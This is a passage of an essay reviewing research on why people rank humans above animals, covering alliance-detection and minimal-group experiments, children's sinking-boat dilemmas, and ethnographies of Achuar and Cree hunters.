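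The experiments used sex as a comparison for two reasons. Our ancestors met both sexes every day, so selection could well have favored noticing a person's sex regardless of current alliances. If people notice race only as a clue to alliances, team colors should make them notice race less but have little effect on how much they notice sex. The comparison also tested whether students who kept track of teams had no attention left for race. They kept track of sex and teams at once without difficulty, so limited attention can't have been why they noticed race less.

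The contrast between race and sex is weaker than the table suggests, though. When the shirts changed, the students' average score for race fell from 2.30 to 1.40, and their average score for sex fell by nearly the same amount, from 4.75 to 3.87. Sorting by sex stayed high mainly because it started so high. The score for race fell more with the new photographs, from 1.86 to 0.37, but the researchers didn't report a second run for sex for comparison.

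### The replication and the missing baseline

Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014), in *Can race really be erased?*, repeated the race experiment with 463 Americans recruited online, and published their plan before collecting data. Team colors again increased sorting by team, from 0.18 to 0.65, and reduced sorting by race, from 0.53 to 0.40. But the reduction in sorting by race was small, with an effect size of 0.09 for the difference between the two shirt conditions, compared with 0.18 and 0.28 in the original pairs of experiments. The Bayes factor was 1.82, meaning that the results were 1.82 times as likely if team colors reduce sorting by race as if they make no difference. Voorspoels and colleagues call this "anecdotal evidence" and found no sign that team colors had erased sorting by race.

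FORRT's *Can race be erased?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records this one as a success. It doesn't list a 2013 attempt by Johnson and Cesario, which found a similarly small drop that was not statistically significant.

The design also had a problem that went unnoticed for almost twenty years. In *The correct way to test the hypothesis*, Pietraszewski (2021) points out that Kurzban and colleagues never varied whether there were teams. Both versions had two racially mixed teams, and only the shirts changed. Testing whether learning about alliances makes people sort less by race requires knowing how much they sort by race when there are no alliances to learn about. Pietraszewski adds that the usual way of correcting the error counts, including the halving, biases the effect sizes.

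Pietraszewski ran the missing comparison with 396 students. Some saw the usual argument between two teams. Others saw the same faces in the same two shirt colors, but with angry remarks that had nothing to do with teams. In two of the team conditions, he removed the shirt colors during the memory test because a student who remembered only that a sentence came from the yellow team could otherwise pick any man in yellow. That would exaggerate sorting by team and might reduce sorting by anything else.

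| What the students saw | Sorting by race (*r*) | Sorting by sex (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Angry remarks, no teams | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Soccer teams | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Basketball teams | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Basketball teams, shirts visible during the test | −0.07 | 0.62 |

Without teams, the students hardly sorted by shirt color. With teams, sorting by race fell by roughly a third, and sorting by sex fell much less or not at all. Sorting by race disappeared only when the shirts stayed visible during the memory test, a condition Pietraszewski included to measure the distortion. So people seem to use race partly as a clue to alliances, but "erased" is too strong. Each condition had only about 40 students, from the same university as those in 2001, so a large replication elsewhere would be useful.

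Peaceful alliances can also reduce sorting by race. Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, replaced the feuding teams with volunteers from two charities, who all wore gray and chatted amiably about building houses and feeding people. Hearing how the volunteers worked together reduced sorting by race, sometimes to nothing, compared with hearing a conversation without such groups. It had no effect on sorting by sex. *Constituents of political cognition* (2015) extended the research to people who share political opinions, and Pietraszewski counts it among the supporting evidence.

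These experiments measure which speakers students confuse with one another in memory, not whose lives the students would save. People have to sort others into groups before they can favor one group, but they can notice that a speaker is a woman without caring less about her. An explanation of species discounting has to cover why people care less about animals as well as why they put them in a separate group.

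### Jaquet's case that species works like a tribe

Jaquet's *Speciesism and Tribalism* (2021) is the most developed attempt to extend this kind of explanation to animals. He argues that the belief that humans matter more comes largely from tribalism, and that this origin makes the belief unjustified. The first claim can be assessed separately from the second.

Jaquet borrows a three-step account of tribalism, in which people pick out the groups that matter around them, use visible markers to decide who belongs to which, and then treat insiders and outsiders differently. He thinks attitudes to animals follow the same steps. First, the line between humans and other animals is very obvious, and he cites evidence that people in many cultures draw it from an early age. Second, it is easy to tell at a glance which creatures are human, because humans walk upright, talk and wear clothes. Finally,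 people generalize about what animals are like, deny them complex thoughts and emotions, and give their interests less weight.

Jaquet takes some of his evidence from the philosopher T. J. Kasperbauer's book *Subhuman* (2017). Kasperbauer reports that infants seem to classify creatures as animals before they distinguish one kind of animal from another, and that some of this tendency may last into adulthood. That would explain why people group chimpanzees with clams even though chimpanzees have far more in common with humans. Kasperbauer also observes that people treat animals better the more they resemble members of human groups. Jaquet concludes that people treat apes better than alligators because apes seem closer to being one of us.

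Jaquet's most direct evidence that people see animals as outsiders comes from six studies by Viki and colleagues (2006). In one, British participants matched each name on a list with the word that suited it best. Some words were about people, such as "person" and "citizen", and others about animals, such as "pet" and "wild". Participants matched animal words with French names more often than with English names.

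This shows that people associate foreigners with animals, which is a common way of belittling foreigners. But comparing someone to an animal only belittles him if animals already rank low, so the result is better evidence of how people see the French than of why they look down on pigs. A British participant may also have found "citizen" a better match for Edward than for Armand for reasons unrelated to animals. If tribalism caused the low ranking of animals, we would expect changing who feels like an ally to raise or lower it, and the word lists don't test that.

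Denial of mind has a similar weakness as evidence of group bias. Someone who thinks the French have no complex emotions is plainly mistaken, so it makes sense to look for a bias behind the belief, but someone who thinks the same of trout may be right. Only underestimates of animals' minds need a special explanation, and people who want to keep eating animals have a motive other than group bias for those.

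Jaquet also cites several studies in which people who accepted speciesist claims more strongly were more likely to accept racist, sexist and homophobic ones. He explains the correlation by saying that these attitudes share a root in tribalism. This is some evidence for his view, although a general liking for hierarchies would produce the same correlation. The correlation also bears only on why some people discount animals more than others do. It can't explain why the great majority of people put humans first, including many who have no noticeable prejudice against foreigners.

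### Alliances, tribes and arbitrary groups

Jaquet's argument combines three accounts of why people favor their own groups. He can combine them because he only needs the favoritism to have evolved somehow. But the accounts imply different things about animals, so anyone asking whether the favoritism extends to species has to separate them.

According to the alliance-detection account, people track who cooperates with whom, and they pay attention to skin color, accents and team shirts only as long as these predict loyalties. If species is another such cue, people should pay less attention to it when humans and animals work on the same side.

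The tribal-instincts account concerns groups that are larger and last longer than coalitions. For at least 50,000 years, people lived in societies of up to a few thousand, whose members shared customs and norms and recognized one another by symbolic markers. People who trusted strangers with the right markers would have gained from it, so selection may have favored a tendency to do so. This could explain loyalty to people one has never met, which is harder to explain by small coalitions. But the loyalty is to people who share one's customs. A foreigner with strange gods and an unintelligible language has the wrong markers, so the account still leaves unexplained why people would prefer him to an animal.

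People also tend to think that members of an ethnic group inherit a hidden essence from their parents, much as they think tigers do. Jaquet uses this as a link between race and tribe. The anthropologist Francisco Gil-White, one of his sources on race, argued in 2001 that this habit evolved for thinking about animal species, and that people later applied it to ethnic groups because these look like species. If he is right, thinking about species shaped thinking about tribes, so the similarity between the two is no evidence that tribalism shaped people's view of animals.

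In minimal-group experiments, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues divided people into groups on trivial grounds and found that they still favored their own group. In a study by Billig and Tajfel (1973), participants knew that the division was random. They allocated money to one another anonymously, and tended to prefer a bigger lead over the other group to a bigger payment for their own. If a random division is enough to produce favoritism, a difference of species surely is too.

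That is a good reason to think that species could become a basis for favoritism, but it doesn't explain why people favor their species in particular. Any label would do, so people might as easily have sided with all mammals against birds, or with everyone who shares their blood type. Jaquet answers that the human species stands out more than those groups do. A bigger difficulty is that, as he acknowledges, the participants in these experiments disadvantaged one another only slightly. He replies that if a meaningless label has some effect, a label that people notice every day should have a much larger one. Perhaps it should, but people also notice every day who is left-handed or tall, and hardly anyone thinks those differences justify killing people for food.

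### Has humanity ever been a coalition?

By Tooby and Cosmides's definition, neither humanity as a whole nor animals as a whole is a coalition. A gazelle and a leopard don't work together for a common goal. Ancestral people met animals as food, dangers and eventually helpers, but never as a rival alliance. Tooby and Cosmides estimate that ancestral human coalitions ranged from two people to, on rare occasions, hundreds. Large coalitions tend to split into factions, and an outside enemy with a large coalition of its own most reliably holds them together. Humanity as a whole has never faced such an enemy, and human groups have often fought each other.

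A defender can reply that a by-product doesn't need a real coalition to trigger it. Most Black Americans and most white Americans have never acted as two teams either, yet people use race as a clue to alliances. Tooby and Cosmides also argue that people readily think of a large group as a single agent, which they call "a useful delusion". Someone can therefore feel loyal to humanity even if humanity has never acted as a group.

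But a label helps tell friends from enemies only if it is more common in one group than the other. Suppose a stranger is as likely to be a friend as an enemy. If 80% of friends and 20% of enemies wear yellow, a yellow shirt raises the chance that he is a friend from 50% to 80%. If all friends and all enemies have human faces, a human face leaves the chance at 50%. The similarity that everybody shares cancels out, as it did with genetic relatedness. Being human therefore couldn't have helped an ancestral human tell allies from rivals.

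The comparison with sex supports the same conclusion. Kurzban and colleagues expected people to have an evolved category for sex, because our ancestors met both sexes constantly, but not for race, because they hardly ever met other races. Our ancestors also met animals constantly, and telling a man from a lion mattered a great deal. By the researchers' reasoning, people should therefore keep distinguishing humans from animals however alliances change, as they do with sex. Jaquet's evidence that the distinction is early and widespread also fits this prediction better than it fits the idea that "human" is a label people can drop in four minutes.

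A researcher could test this by showing participants two search-and-rescue teams, each with people and dogs, pairing every photograph with something that the individual had done, and recording the participants' memory errors. If species is a clue to alliances, participants should confuse a handler with a dog from the same team more often than they would if there were no teams. They would probably rarely confuse a person with a dog under any conditions, but that rarity would only show that people classify humans and dogs separately for reasons other than alliance, and alliances could still affect whom they care about.

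### Pets, strangers and enemies

If people discount animals because they don't see them as allies, then they should favor an animal that is an ally over a human who isn't. Topolski and colleagues (2013) came close to testing this. They asked people whether they would save a pet or a person from a runaway bus if they could save only one. About 40% said they would save their own pet over a foreign tourist. Far fewer would save someone else's pet over the tourist, and hardly anyone chose their own pet over a sibling.

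So a personal bond with an animal can offset much of the preference for humans. In *Humans first*, hardly anyone chose an unknown chimpanzee over an equally capable human. The two studies used different dilemmas, so the comparison is only rough, but the gap is very large. The Polish study, in which dogs did better against humans than chimpanzees did, also fits, since dogs have long worked for people and chimpanzees haven't.

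Still, the majority saved the tourist. The owner has lived with her dog for years, and it might well defend her, while the tourist has never done anything for her and never will. If alliance were all that mattered, most people should have chosen the dog. It is also unclear whether the 40% chose the dog as an ally, because people also get attached to cats that have never cooperated with anyone. Caviola's studies suggest that feeling more connected to animals isn't enough to remove the preference for humans.

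A tourist is also only a stranger, whereas the strongest form of the prediction is that people should favor a loyal animal over a hostile human. Testing that would require a choice between, say, a guide dog and a man who had joined an enemy army. The students in Petrinovich's dilemmas gave a person's Nazism about as much weight as species, so they might well save an animal over a sufficiently hateful human. But they might let him die because they thought he deserved it, which isn't the same as seeing him as a member of a rival coalition.

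Alliances only partly explain how people treat different animals. In many countries, people treat dogs and horses better than pigs, and dogs and horses have also been more useful as companions and helpers. But people often ate oxen that had spent their working lives pulling plows. Animals that threaten people also aren't always treated worst. In the survey by Miralles and colleagues, participants were surprisingly willing to spare the great white shark. If species discounting were hostility toward a rival side, people should treat sharks and wolves worst, but they kill chickens by the billion.

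### Animals as missing partners

On a rival evolutionary account, moral concern evolved to help people find and keep cooperative partners, and animals don't trigger it. People may therefore favor humans without having anything against animals. A farmer can slaughter a cow without hating her or seeing her as an enemy, because she doesn't trigger the concern he feels for a neighbor.

Tooby and Cosmides's theory of conscience suggests how this might work, though it is a theory about relations between people. They propose that people evolved to take one another's wishes seriously because others could reward or punish them, and could do this much more effectively by joining forces. A farmer who cheats his neighbor may turn the whole village against him. A cow can't complain to the village, recruit other cows or refuse to deal with him next year. She also can't coordinate with him as another person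 could, by reading his face and guessing what he will do while he does the same with her. Dogs are better at this than cows, which may be one reason people care more about them.

This account requires only that nearly all of our ancestors' partners were human, not that humanity was a coalition or that animals were a rival one. Our ancestors' enemies were human too, but an enemy, unlike a gazelle, could make peace, marry into the band or become an ally against someone worse. A human face may therefore have been an excellent sign of who could become a friend, while being useless for telling friends from enemies.

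Hostility toward animals and a lack of concern for them should have different effects. Participants in the minimal-group studies accepted less money for their own group in order to widen its lead over the other. If people saw animals as a rival group, some should be willing to give human patients less medicine if that put them further ahead of chimpanzees. If people simply lack concern for animals, they should have no wish to harm them for its own sake, and should treat them kindly when doing so requires no sacrifice. The second pattern seems much closer to how most people behave, although none of these experiments compared the two directly.

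Kahane and Caviola found that people are more willing to sacrifice pigs to save other pigs than humans to save other humans. This finding also fits a lack of concern for animals better than it fits rivalry between groups. The dilemma about pigs had no human side to favor, so rivalry can't have caused the difference. But if rules against sacrificing individuals evolved among partners who could hold one another to them, we would expect people to apply those rules less strictly to pigs.

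Concern for babies and people with severe cognitive impairments is harder for this account to explain, since many of them can't reward, punish or coordinate with anybody. Participants in *Humans first* nevertheless put impaired humans well ahead of chimpanzees. A defender might say that people respond with concern to the usual signs of a partner, such as a human face and voice, rather than to an estimate of what the individual can do. That is plausible, and it would explain concern for newborns. But then the account relies on resemblance, as the by-product version of the kinship explanation does, and the two become difficult to tell apart.

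The experiment with enhanced chimpanzees in *Humans first* comes closest to testing the coalition explanation. If that explanation is right, people should value an animal at least as intelligent as a human more like a human, because it would make a capable partner. Most people still chose the human over an equally capable chimpanzee, but they had read only about the chimpanzees' intelligence, not about anything the chimpanzees had done for others. The charity experiments suggest that accounts of individuals helping one another can, within minutes, change how people categorize them. A better test would have participants choose between a human stranger and a chimpanzee that had spent years working alongside people.

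## Children's choices as a test of whether the preference is learned

If people learn to put humans first, young children should do it less than adults, because they have had less time to learn. Children in the United States, Poland and Spain favor humans less than adults there do, and the psychologists who found this suspect that people learn the strong adult preference from those around them. They may be right, but the age at which a trait appears is weaker evidence of its origin than it seems.

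### Dogs, pigs and sinking boats

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks and colleagues recruited 622 people, American adults and children aged five to nine, and analyzed the answers of 554. Participants imagined two sinking boats, one carrying people and the other dogs or pigs. They chose which boat to save or answered "can't decide". The number of passengers varied from one to 100.

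With one passenger in each boat, 85% of adults saved the person rather than the dog, and 8% saved the dog. Among the children, 35% saved the person, 28% saved the dog and the rest couldn't decide. Children cared less about pigs, but only 57% saved a person over a pig, compared with 93% of adults, and most children saved ten pigs over one person. When one boat held 100 dogs, 71% of children saved the dogs, while 61% of adults still saved the one person. (The paper's abstract has "almost all adults" making that choice, which is hard to square with 61%.)

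Some children may have picked the larger number, but the pattern held without those who seemed to do so, such as children who saved ten plates over a person. Others may have said which passengers they liked rather than which it was right to save. A second, smaller study therefore asked what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do, and the results were similar. The children also didn't have a higher opinion of animals' minds than adults did, since their ratings of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are, and how much they can suffer, were about the same as adults' ratings.

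Children's preference for humans didn't increase significantly between the ages of five and nine. Wilks and colleagues infer that the strong preference seen in adults develops later, perhaps in adolescence, when young people find out about meat production and animal experiments and absorb the view that animals matter less. They accept that a mild preference for humans may not have to be learned.

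In Paruzel Czachura's Polish study, children steered a toy train toward Lego people or Lego animals. All the children attended Catholic religion classes at school, which Paruzel Czachura had expected to make attitudes to animals harsher, yet they favored humans less than Polish adults did. Early religious instruction therefore doesn't seem to produce the adult ranking by the age of nine, though its effect might appear later.

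### Separating species from intelligence

Adults may favor humans more than children do because they give animals less weight based on species alone, or because they care more about intelligence, which humans usually have more of. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) set out to separate these explanations in *Becoming Speciesist*. Adults still favor humans when mental capacities are equal, but nobody had tested children this way before.

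The researchers told participants that a magical snow had fallen long ago on people and monkeys. The snow made some of each much smarter and others much less smart, and their descendants inherited the change. Participants saw people and monkeys in two colors. Only those of one color could speak, solve difficult puzzles or plan for the future. A person and a monkey of the same color were equally smart. All of them felt pain and emotions equally and could easily survive on their own. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a comprehension question twice.

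The participants were 58 children and 64 adults in the United States, and 94 children and 91 adults in Spain. The children were six to ten years old. Both children and adults again chose which of two sinking boats to save. In the table, −1 would mean that everyone saved the individual named first, and 1 would mean that everyone saved the one named second.

| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
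|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart person or less smart monkey | −0.77 | 0.12 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| Smart person or equally smart monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less smart person or equally less smart monkey | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Less smart person or smart monkey | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| Smart person or monkey smarter than any human | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |
| Smart person or less smart person | −0.50 | 0.00 | −0.37 | −0.31 |
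| Smart monkey or less smart monkey | −0.52 | −0.19 | −0.48 | −0.34 |

When the person and the monkey were equally smart, adults in both countries still favored the person much more than children did. This suggests that adults favor humans more not only because they care more about intelligence. Caviola and colleagues conclude that species discounting strengthens as children grow up.

It is less clear whether people also come to care more about intelligence. American adults preferred the smarter of two people, but American children showed no preference. Spanish children preferred the smarter person about as much as Spanish adults did, so how much they valued intelligence can't easily explain why the children favored humans less than the adults did.

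The researchers also considered whether children side with less intelligent beings because they seem helpless. If so, they should have favored a monkey less when it was smarter. American children leaned slightly toward the person when the monkey became as smart as the person, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Children in both countries were also most inclined to save the monkey that was smarter than any human.

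The American children's averages are somewhat suspect because most are close to zero, the average expected from random answers. These children were also younger, averaging 6.7 years old compared with 8.5 in Spain. The Spanish results are more convincing because those children reliably preferred smarter individuals, so they had evidently followed the story.

Spanish participants also chose between one person and five monkeys, and here children and adults no longer differed significantly. Caviola and colleagues find this result hard to interpret. The adults may have cared more about numbers, which would have offset their greater concern for species. When one smart person was in one boat and five less smart people were in the other, adults leaned clearly toward the five, with an average of 0.53, while the children's average was only 0.17. Replacing one monkey with five also moved the adults'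 average further than the children's in all four comparisons.

### Do teenagers discount animals most?

The change may begin before adolescence. Caviola and colleagues cite research in which children reported how much they cared about various individuals. Five-year-olds typically put more animals at the center of their concern, while ten-year-olds put more humans there. If children then kept gradually absorbing the adult ranking, teenagers should fall between children and adults.

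McGuire, Bagus and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*. They surveyed 100 British children aged 9 to 11, 76 adolescents aged 12 to 17, and 113 adults. Participants rated their agreement with six statements, such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans", on a seven-point scale. After adjusting for gender and attitudes to eating animals, they found that adolescents scored 0.62 points higher than children and 0.49 points higher than adults. Children and adults did not differ significantly.

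The lack of a difference between children and adults is only weak evidence against the idea that the preference strengthens with age. Judging by the degrees of freedom McGuire and colleagues report, this analysis included only 202 of the 289 participants. If it included every adolescent and adult, it included only 13 children, and the wide margin of error for the children is consistent with a group of about that size. The analysis also adjusted for attitudes to eating animals, which may have hidden part of the difference, since 39% of the children approved of eating them, compared with 56% of the adults. Better evidence comes from an earlier study with 479 participants, McGuire, Palmer and Faber's *The development of speciesism* (2022), which found that children aged 9 to 11 scored lower on speciesism than both young and older adults.

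The gap between adolescents and adults has much stronger statistical support, but the two groups may differ in more than age. The adolescents answered in school classrooms, while the adults had signed up through an online survey site. About 16% of the adults were vegetarian or vegan, roughly twice the researchers' figure for Britain, so the adults may have been unusually sympathetic to animals. Faunalytics' *Adolescents Are More Speciesist Than Adults* summarizes another British comparison with a similar result, but that comparison also had 113 adults, so the two studies may share participants.

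If teenagers do discount animals the most, the preference could be either learned or evolved. Teenagers are learning how farms work and are anxious to fit in, and some adults may have second thoughts later. But adolescence is also when bodies mature, and evolved social motives might mature with them. Wilks and colleagues had suggested that the change happens in adolescence, which counts in their favor, but someone who believed in a biological timetable could easily have guessed the same. They also found that older American adults favored humans over dogs slightly more than younger ones did. That would be surprising if people simply came to value animals more as they aged past their teens, unless the generations differ. None of these researchers followed the same people as they grew up, so they can't tell changes with age from differences between generations.

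### Where children start

Psychologists long thought that children start out with a human-centered view of the living world. *Humans (really) are animals* describes the main evidence, an experiment by Susan Carey (1985). Children learned about an unfamiliar biological property, such as having an omentum, in either a human or a dog, and then judged which other creatures shared it. Four-year-olds extended the property to many animals if they had learned it about a human, but not if they had learned it about a dog. Older children and adults extended it in both cases. Carey took this to mean that young children understand animals by comparing them with people, and have to outgrow that habit.

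Herrmann, Waxman and Medin (2010) devised a version of the task that three-year-olds could manage. They found the human-centered pattern in urban five-year-olds but not in three-year-olds, and concluded that city children acquire it between those ages. *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind* (Neldner, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which four-year-olds from rural areas, and from Menominee, Yucatán and Wichí Indigenous communities, also did not show the pattern. According to *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, children develop it in societies where they have little contact with animals. *Humans (really) are animals* found that picture books can also influence how urban five-year-olds answer.

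So Carey's experiment is poor evidence that children are born putting humans at the center. A city child knows people far better than she knows dogs, so people may be her best example of a living thing. The experiment is also poor evidence about moral priority, because it concerns biology and not whose life matters. In the boat dilemmas, urban American children aged five and older gave dogs nearly the same weight as people. Children can evidently use humans as a model for understanding animals without valuing humans much more.

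Neldner and colleagues interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents aged 4 to 17 and 190 adults in 33 communities. Participants generally said that animals have thoughts and feelings, but in every society they denied, from an early age, that animals think like humans. Humans may have evolved to see their own minds as special, or children everywhere may notice that animals don't talk. Either way, this belief isn't enough to produce the adult preference, since American children who thought people were smarter than dogs were still often willing to save the dog.

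Within a few months of birth, infants already tend to look longer at human faces than at monkeys' faces, and to prefer speech to monkey calls. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* reports that six-month-olds would rather watch someone speak to a person and grasp an object than speak to an object and grasp a person. At that age, they expect people to be treated differently from objects.

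This is useful knowledge for a baby, who depends on people for food and protection, but paying attention to someone isn't the same as giving her interests more weight. Babies also stare at things that surprise them. In *Is speciesism inevitable?*, Piazza mentions research suggesting that young children would rather play with a hamster than with an exciting action figure, but a child who loves playing with a hamster may still pull its fur. If an early interest in human faces led directly to putting humans first, five-year-olds should already do so strongly. At most, that interest makes the adult preference easier to acquire later.

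### What the age of onset can prove

A preference for humans could have evolved and still appear only in adolescence, as beards do. It might have been of little use earlier, since small children don't hunt large animals or decide who gets food in a famine. A preference that appears early could also be learned. For example, newborns prefer the language their mothers spoke during pregnancy, a preference they can only have learned by hearing it in the womb.

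The late onset counts against a simple version of the group-bias explanation. Wilks and colleagues point out that children favor their own groups over other groups of people as early as the preschool years. If that bias automatically treated animals as outsiders, five-year-olds should value them much less than people. Yet many save the dog, even though they can tell a person from a dog. A defender of the explanation could reply that children don't yet see animals as outsiders. But then something must lead them to see animals that way later, and the obvious candidate is what they learn from the people around them. The defender could instead propose a second evolved mechanism that matures later, but so far there is no independent evidence for one.

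The narrowing of concern may not be specific to animals, however. In *When development constricts our moral circle* (2025), Marshall, Wilks and colleagues report that in several domains younger children extend moral concern more widely than older ones. If concern for unfamiliar people narrows too, learning about farms and slaughterhouses can't fully explain the change. Children may be learning more generally whom they are responsible for, or their social motives may be maturing.

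A more basic problem with inferring that people learn the adult preference is that children may have learned their fondness for animals. City children grow up with cuddly toys, friendly cartoon pigs and storybook bears who wear clothes. If people naturally tend to put humans first, but this upbringing holds the tendency back for several years, children would favor humans weakly and adults strongly, as researchers have found. Wilks and colleagues acknowledge that young urban children mostly meet animals in a positive, humanlike form. Their participants came mainly from urban areas, and the Polish children had no daily access to farms.

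Farm children would therefore be a good comparison. Many of them see early on that people raise animals to kill them. If people acquire the adult preference by learning how others use animals, farm children should acquire it years before city children. If it follows a biological timetable, both groups should acquire it at about the same age. Even if farm children did acquire it earlier, the reason could be that they see fewer animals portrayed as little people.

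Studies of children in foraging societies without livestock or industrial meat would help show whether farming matters. If these children grew up to put humans first as strongly as Americans do, farming couldn't be necessary for the preference. But they could still learn it from seeing adults hunt and eat animals. Researchers might also study people who rarely see animals used for food, such as those in the many Jain families in India that have avoided meat for generations. A weak preference among Jain adults would show that culture can keep it weak, though not whether the diet or the religious teaching of nonviolence was responsible. A strong preference despite both would be much better evidence for an unlearned tendency than anything researchers have found in American or European children.

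Researchers could also follow the same children from about age eight to eighteen, giving them the boat dilemmas every year. Children vary in when they reach puberty and when they learn what happens in slaughterhouses, so researchers could see whether the preference for humans grows after puberty begins, regardless of what a child knows about farming, or after the child learns where meat comes from, regardless of her stage of puberty.

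## The cultural explanation, from hunting peoples to meat eaters

If children learn from adults to rank humans far above animals, something must have first led adults to adopt that ranking. Scholars have proposed the domestication of animals, Greek and Christian doctrine, and early modern European thought. Each proposal requires a comparison with people the change didn't affect, and scholars usually cite hunting peoples who regard many animals as persons. These peoples believe they owe animals a great deal, but they also kill and eat them, so it is hard to tell how much weight they give an animal's interests.

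### Persons that people eat

The Achuar live in the rainforest on the border between Ecuador and Peru, where the men hunt and the women grow manioc. In *Beyond nature and culture*, the anthropologist Descola (2013) describes an Achuar hunter named Chumpi, who had always used a blowpipe until he bartered for a shotgun. Chumpi fired it at random into a troop of woolly monkeys, killing three or four and wounding several more. He took three home and left another dying in the fork of a tree. The next day a venomous snake bit his wife. Chumpi was sure that a spirit that protects game had sent the snake, because he had killed more monkeys than his family needed and ignored the wounded ones.

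Descola tried to console Chumpi by pointing out that eagles and jaguars kill monkeys without qualms. Chumpi answered that woolly monkeys and toucans are persons, as humans are, and that humans have to respect those they kill. He said the jaguar is a person too, but it respects nothing.

The Achuar believe that most plants and animals have a soul like a human's, which lets them feel emotions and exchange messages with other species. A woman treats her garden plants as her children, and a man treats the animals he hunts as brothers-in-law. Relations between brothers-in-law are tense, because a man's relatives by marriage are his usual political allies but also his nearest enemies in a feud. Chumpi said that men kill such relatives in vendettas, but that they are still relatives. So for him, a person is someone he must treat with restraint but may also have a good reason to kill.

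The Achuar call themselves "complete persons" and rank other persons, including many animals, mainly by how well they can communicate. Neighboring tribes with similar dialects come close to the top. Spanish speakers come lower because misunderstandings are common, and animals lower still because they answer only in dreams. In the Achuar view, most insects and fish have no soul and stand outside society altogether. The sharp line therefore falls between monkeys and most fish, not between people and monkeys. Ranking beings by how well they communicate fits the idea that moral concern evolved for potential partners. It also shows that people can put themselves at the top without keeping herds or reading the Bible.

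Many other peoples of the Americas hold similar views. *Cosmological Deixis and Amerindian Perspectivism* (Viveiros de Castro, 1998) describes a common belief that animals see themselves as humans. In this view, a jaguar lapping up blood sees manioc beer, and tapirs see a great ceremonial house where people see a muddy waterhole. In the myths, animals are former humans who lost their humanity, which reverses the order that Europeans learn from evolutionary theory. The belief usually covers only some species, mostly great predators and the main animals that people hunt.

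For a hunter who thinks this way, eating an animal amounts to cannibalism, and the animal's spirit may take revenge by making the eater ill. An Inuit shaman told the explorer Rasmussen that "human food consists entirely of souls". Some peoples therefore forbid certain meats. Others rely on a shaman to remove the animal's personhood before anyone eats it, for instance by turning the meat into plant food through ritual.

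### What hunters owe their prey

The Cree of northern Canada have a different solution, which Tim Ingold describes in a chapter of Manning and Serpell's *Animals and Human Society* (1994). In the Cree view, an animal chooses to present itself to the hunter. He eats the meat, and the animal's soul goes free and takes on new flesh. In return, the hunter must kill without causing undue pain, take only what people need, share the meat and dispose of the bones properly. If he breaks these rules, animals will stop coming to him.

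The Cree may give a caribou's interests the same weight as a person's, but their hunting rules don't prove it. Hunters may follow the rules out of respect for the animals or only out of fear of the consequences. A disrespectful hunter expects to go hungry, and the Koyukon of Alaska believe that an offender or a close relative may fall ill or even die.

The killing also doesn't prove that the Cree discount animals' interests. An animal whose soul returns in a new body loses much less than one that dies for good, so a hunter who believed in its return could give its interests full weight and still shoot it. He and a vegetarian might disagree only about what death does to a caribou.

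Chumpi's case is more revealing because he also mentioned killing people. An Achuar man may kill a monkey simply to feed his family, whereas he kills his human brothers-in-law in feuds. That suggests he needs less reason to kill a monkey, although the comparison is loose and Descola wasn't trying to measure anyone's priorities. He doesn't describe asking the Achuar whether they would pull a stranger or a monkey out of a river. Ethnographies like his are excellent evidence that people can live without a strict division between humans and everything else, but they don't show whether those people would choose differently from Americans in a rescue dilemma.

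### Three dates for the change

People who call the preference "recent" mean very different things by it, and each proposed date would need its own kind of evidence:

| Proposed turning point | What supposedly changed | What would show that the preference dates from then |
|---|---|---|
| Domestication, about 10,000 years ago | People began to own and control animals | Peoples without livestock put humans first much less than herders and farmers do |
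| Greek and Christian doctrine, from the fourth century BC | Scholars ranked humans above animals, and the Church taught that God had given humans dominion | People outside this tradition put humans first much less, and converts came to do so more |
| Early modern Europe, about 1500 to 1800 | Philosophers and scientists set humanity apart from nature | Europeans gave animals' interests much more weight before this period than after it |

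### Domestication

Ingold describes domestication as a move from trust to domination. Trusting someone, in his sense, means depending on them while leaving them free to refuse. The Cree hunter trusts the caribou because he needs it to come and believes that forcing it would drive it away. A herder also depends on his animals and may care for them tenderly, but he decides where they go and when they die, and he controls them with tools such as whips, harnesses and hobbles.

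Ingold denies that herders see their animals as mere things. He compares herding to slavery. A slave driver uses a whip because the slave has a will to break, and a herder likewise uses force on creatures he knows can resist. Ingold writes that herders may rank animals below free people but that, as far as he knows, none of them put animals in a separate domain of being. He regards the strict division between humanity and nature as Western. If he is right, domestication lowered animals' rank but didn't create that division. He also found that relations between people changed among reindeer herders in northern Eurasia, where leaders came to dominate their human assistants, whereas hunters had shared as equals.

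Animals Voice's *Misothery*, an essay on an advocacy website, makes a much stronger claim. According to the essay, farming societies invented "misothery", or contempt for animals, to justify exploiting them. On this view, hunters felt kinship with animals, and farmers had to destroy that feeling.

In *One Man's Meat* (2011), the zoologist James Serpell argues that killing animals troubles hunters too, which is a reason to doubt that the need for such a license began with farming. He draws on the archaeologist Steven Mithen, who thinks that roughly 40,000 years ago people began to use their knowledge of their own minds to imagine what animals think and feel. This made them better hunters because they could predict what an animal would do. But hunters who think of an animal as something like a person also feel that killing it is something like murder.

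Serpell suggests that many hunting peoples' customs help them live with this feeling. The Aranda of central Australia, for example, belong to clans that each have a special tie to one species. Members of the Emu clan may eat a little emu, but never the fat, which is supposed to be the best part. They also perform ceremonies to keep emus plentiful. Serpell thinks looking after one species lets a hunter kill all the others with a clear conscience. He half-seriously wonders whether his devotion to his dog and cat does the same for him. He suspects that herders may feel the conflict even more sharply than hunters because they know their animals so well.

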